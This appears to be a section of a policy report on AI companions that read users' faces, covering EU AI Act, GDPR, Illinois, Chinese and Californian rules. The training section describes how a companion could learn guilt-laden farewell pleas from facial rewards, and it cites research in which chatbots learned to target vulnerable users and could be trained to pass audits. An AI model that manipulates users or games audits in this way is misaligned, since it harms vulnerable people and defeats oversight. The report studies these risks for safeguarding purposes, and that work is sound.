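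The EU's AI Act leaves room for some concealment in research. It does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. For example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that researchers testing whether people can tell a talking AI from a human need not reveal which it is. Data protection law and research ethics still apply. The exemption might not cover a study of a commercial companion, or a study that uses software its maker also sells for other purposes.

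Researchers could measure how much disclosure matters by telling a random half of the participants the full purpose. Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimate of 125 people, they would need about 500 to detect whether disclosure eliminated the plea's effect on the face, and about 2,000 to detect whether it halved the effect. The fully informed group would better indicate how a commercial detector would perform, because EU law requires companies to tell users about emotion recognition. The other group would show more clearly how pleas affect people who aren't expecting them.

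Debriefing has to reveal the deception and explain why its effects can last. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores for telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Many still partly believed the scores after learning they were invented. Debriefing worked better when it also explained how such beliefs persist. A participant who has spent 16 evenings with a companion may likewise keep feeling guilty about leaving it, so the researchers should show them each plea, say who wrote it and explain why the guilt may last.

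### When a frown becomes an emotion in EU law

Under the AI Act, software counts as emotion recognition if it is meant to work out what people feel or intend from their biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voice and typing rhythm. The definition excludes detecting "readily apparent" expressions, such as a frown or a smile, unless they are used to infer an emotion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) classify concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling.

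This is close to the distinction that FACS makes between movement and feeling. Applied to the student's half-smile and some related cases, it gives these results:

| What the software reports | Is it emotion recognition? |
|---|---|
| "Left AU12, slight, from 3.0 to 4.2 seconds" | Probably not, if nobody uses it to infer a feeling |
| The same code, which a researcher then interprets as amusement | Unclear |
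| "The user is amused" | Yes |
| "The user has an angry attitude" | Yes |
| "The user is tired" | No, because tiredness is a physical state |
| "The user is upset", judging by typing rhythm | Yes |
| "The user is upset", judging only by the words | No, because the text is not biometric data |

The first answer is only "probably not" because a slight movement that a coder finds by checking the video frame by frame is hardly "readily apparent". The second is unclear because the Act does not specify who has to make the inference, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* points out. A program that outputs only action units might therefore meet the definition when a psychologist uses it to study guilt but not when a dentist uses it to study jaw movement.

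A company probably could not escape the rules by claiming that its detector goes straight from action units to "possible manipulation" without inferring any feeling. The Commission interprets "emotions or intentions" broadly and warns companies not to avoid the rules by calling emotions "attitudes". But its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### What follows from that classification

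The AI Act's obligations start at different times, and the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed some of them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect on filmed companion chats |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | An employer or school may not do it, except for medical or safety reasons |
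| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Covers some companions, with or without a camera |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | The organisation using the system must tell everyone exposed to it |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Emotion recognition that remains legal must meet stricter requirements |

The dates for the bans come from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, and the date for high-risk systems from the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

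Whether the workplace and school ban applies depends on who requires the system. A student could choose to use an emotion-reading language app at home, but his university could not require it for a course. The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. The Commission excludes general wellbeing monitoring, so an employer could not justify filming staff with an AI companion as a way to protect them from stress.

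The duty to tell people extends to children and to anyone else the system analyses, which would include the partner behind the sofa. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the duty also covers recordings that software analyses later. The notice under the AI Act need not explain why the system is running, but the GDPR requires that explanation. Giving notice does not make the filming lawful.

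A detector designed to protect its user could still count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a smart watch that tells its wearer what mood they are in as high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result. By the same reasoning, an alarm that stays on the user's laptop would probably count too. The draft also says that language-based companions are not high-risk as such, but may become so if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

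### Would the ban on manipulation need facial evidence?

The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

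The law is broader in some ways than the philosophical view of manipulation as hidden influence. It can cover people who notice the influence but cannot resist it, and systems that learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, for instance from training on human approval. But its requirement of significant harm excludes a great deal. The reply "I exist solely for you, remember?" kept people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment for an average of 42 seconds, which is hardly significant harm. Months of such replies might qualify, because the Commission recognises that psychological harm can accumulate. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially suicidal.

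None of these conditions requires a recording of anyone's face. An authority needs a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, and it can act before the harm occurs. It usually asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group concerned. Facial coding is better suited to that question than to judging one user, because it is more accurate when results are averaged across people. A controlled experiment on how long people stay would be more direct evidence. The Commission also allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

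According to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an unofficial guide to the Act, a user's consent cannot make a banned practice lawful.

### Sensitive data and face geometry

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Under the GDPR, the data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and special protection applies when the purpose is to identify a person. Action-unit scores that only track a frown may not qualify.

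The scores may still be sensitive for another reason. Reduced smiling can suggest depression, and a still face can suggest Parkinson's disease, so anyone who uses the scores to infer such a condition is handling health data. The conversation may also reveal the user's sex life, which the law protects in the same way. Explicit consent is the most obvious legal basis for using this data, but the GDPR has others, including one for research.

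Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of "face geometry". A private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must publish a schedule for deleting the data and may not sell or profit from it. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation. If the law applied to the proposed experiment and all 400 participants lived in Illinois, a negligent mistake in the consent form could lead to claims totaling $400,000.

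It is unclear whether Illinois's biometric privacy law applies to action units. The software places landmarks on the face, which could count as scanning its geometry. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law does not cover numerical descriptions of a face that cannot identify anyone. A researcher who deletes the landmarks and stores the scores without names would have a stronger defence than one who keeps everything, but getting written releases would be safer. A separate Illinois law, passed in 2025, forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states.

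### Do China or California call for reading faces?

China has gone furthest in making companies responsible for users' emotional dependence. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* that rules aimed at curbing this dependence took effect in mid-July 2026. They ban minors from having relationships with AI and require companies to warn a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental crisis. Worries about the country's falling birth rate were among the motives.

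The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 show how such duties might work. They would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence while protecting their privacy, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. They did not require a camera, so a company could look instead at what users write and how many hours they spend in the app. The rules would also have barred companion services from obstructing users who want to leave, and required them to stop promptly when asked. An inspector could check this by looking in the chat log for what the companion did after a user said goodbye.

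California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, focuses on suicide and minors. Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. They must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027 they must report each year on their crisis referrals, using "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't specify those methods, and the evidence earlier in this report doesn't make a webcam the obvious choice. The law also doesn't forbid guilt-laden pleas. An early version would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that part.

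None of these laws requires companies to read faces. A company with a duty to notice distress might still read faces to meet it, and could then use the signal for other purposes.

### Training on the user's face

Researchers have already used facial reactions to train AI for harmless purposes. In *Learning via Social Awareness* (2018), Jaques and colleagues recorded people's faces as they looked at sketches by a drawing program. They then adjusted the program to make sketches predicted to produce more positive expressions. In later tests, other viewers rated the new sketches higher than the old ones and responded to them with more positive expressions.

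Cui and colleagues applied a similar idea to actions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). People watched a software agent perform a task badly, and a neural network learned to estimate from their faces how good or bad each event was. Live reactions then helped the agent improve. The viewers did not have to press a button or give instructions.

A companion with access to the camera could learn in the same way:

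1. It answers a goodbye with one of several replies.
2. Software scores the user's face over the next few seconds.
3. The system converts the scores into a reward. It might reward smiles, or any facial pattern that has tended to come before a longer stay.
4. Training makes the replies with the highest rewards more common.

The system could learn to use guilt trips just by detecting which replies lead to more of the rewarded facial pattern. Nobody at the company would have to write a guilt trip or know what a frown means.

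A weak signal is much less of a problem for training than for detecting manipulation, because a detector has to be right about one user and one message, while training can average over a huge number of them. The earlier calculation suggested that about 2,000 reactions would reveal a facial effect of 0.125 standard deviations. A service that received 100,000 goodbyes a day would collect that many in about half an hour. The technology could therefore help a company influence its users in general even if it is too inaccurate to protect a particular user.

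It is less clear how much the camera would add. Companies already know which users stay and what they write, and in Höfling and Alpers's study of advertisements, action units added little to people's own ratings. Facial reactions might be most useful when a user leaves without answering, or when a company wants to know which sentence of a long reply had an effect.

Training on ordinary user feedback can teach a chatbot to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A camera might give a companion another way to find such users, for example by detecting who looks sad at the word "goodbye".

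EU law would not necessarily prevent a companion from reading users' faces to become more engaging. Under the Commission's draft on high-risk systems, software that reads players' excitement and anger so that a company can improve a game is high-risk but not forbidden. Such a companion could fall into the same category, unless it also met the conditions of the ban on manipulation.

### Keeping the measurement away from the company

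The most important safeguard is to have someone other than the companion's provider measure the reactions. A university or auditor could run the camera through a separate app, so that neither the video nor the scores reach the chatbot. The provider would receive only averages for each type of message, after the study ends. A contract should forbid the provider from training on individual reactions. The university or auditor should delete the link between the scores and users' accounts as soon as the analysis allows.

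The GDPR supports this separation, because a company that collects data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. But a broad consent form could list "improving our service" among the purposes from the start. Users should be able to refuse that purpose and still take part in the safety study.

Even averages can help a company manipulate people. If an auditor reports that users frown less at "one more thing" than at "Please don't leave, I need you!", the company could switch to the first reply and call this an improvement, even though that reply kept people chatting far longer in the farewell experiment. An auditor should therefore also report how long each reply keeps people chatting and what they think of it once they know its purpose. The auditor should keep some test messages secret so that the company can't train its companion to pass.
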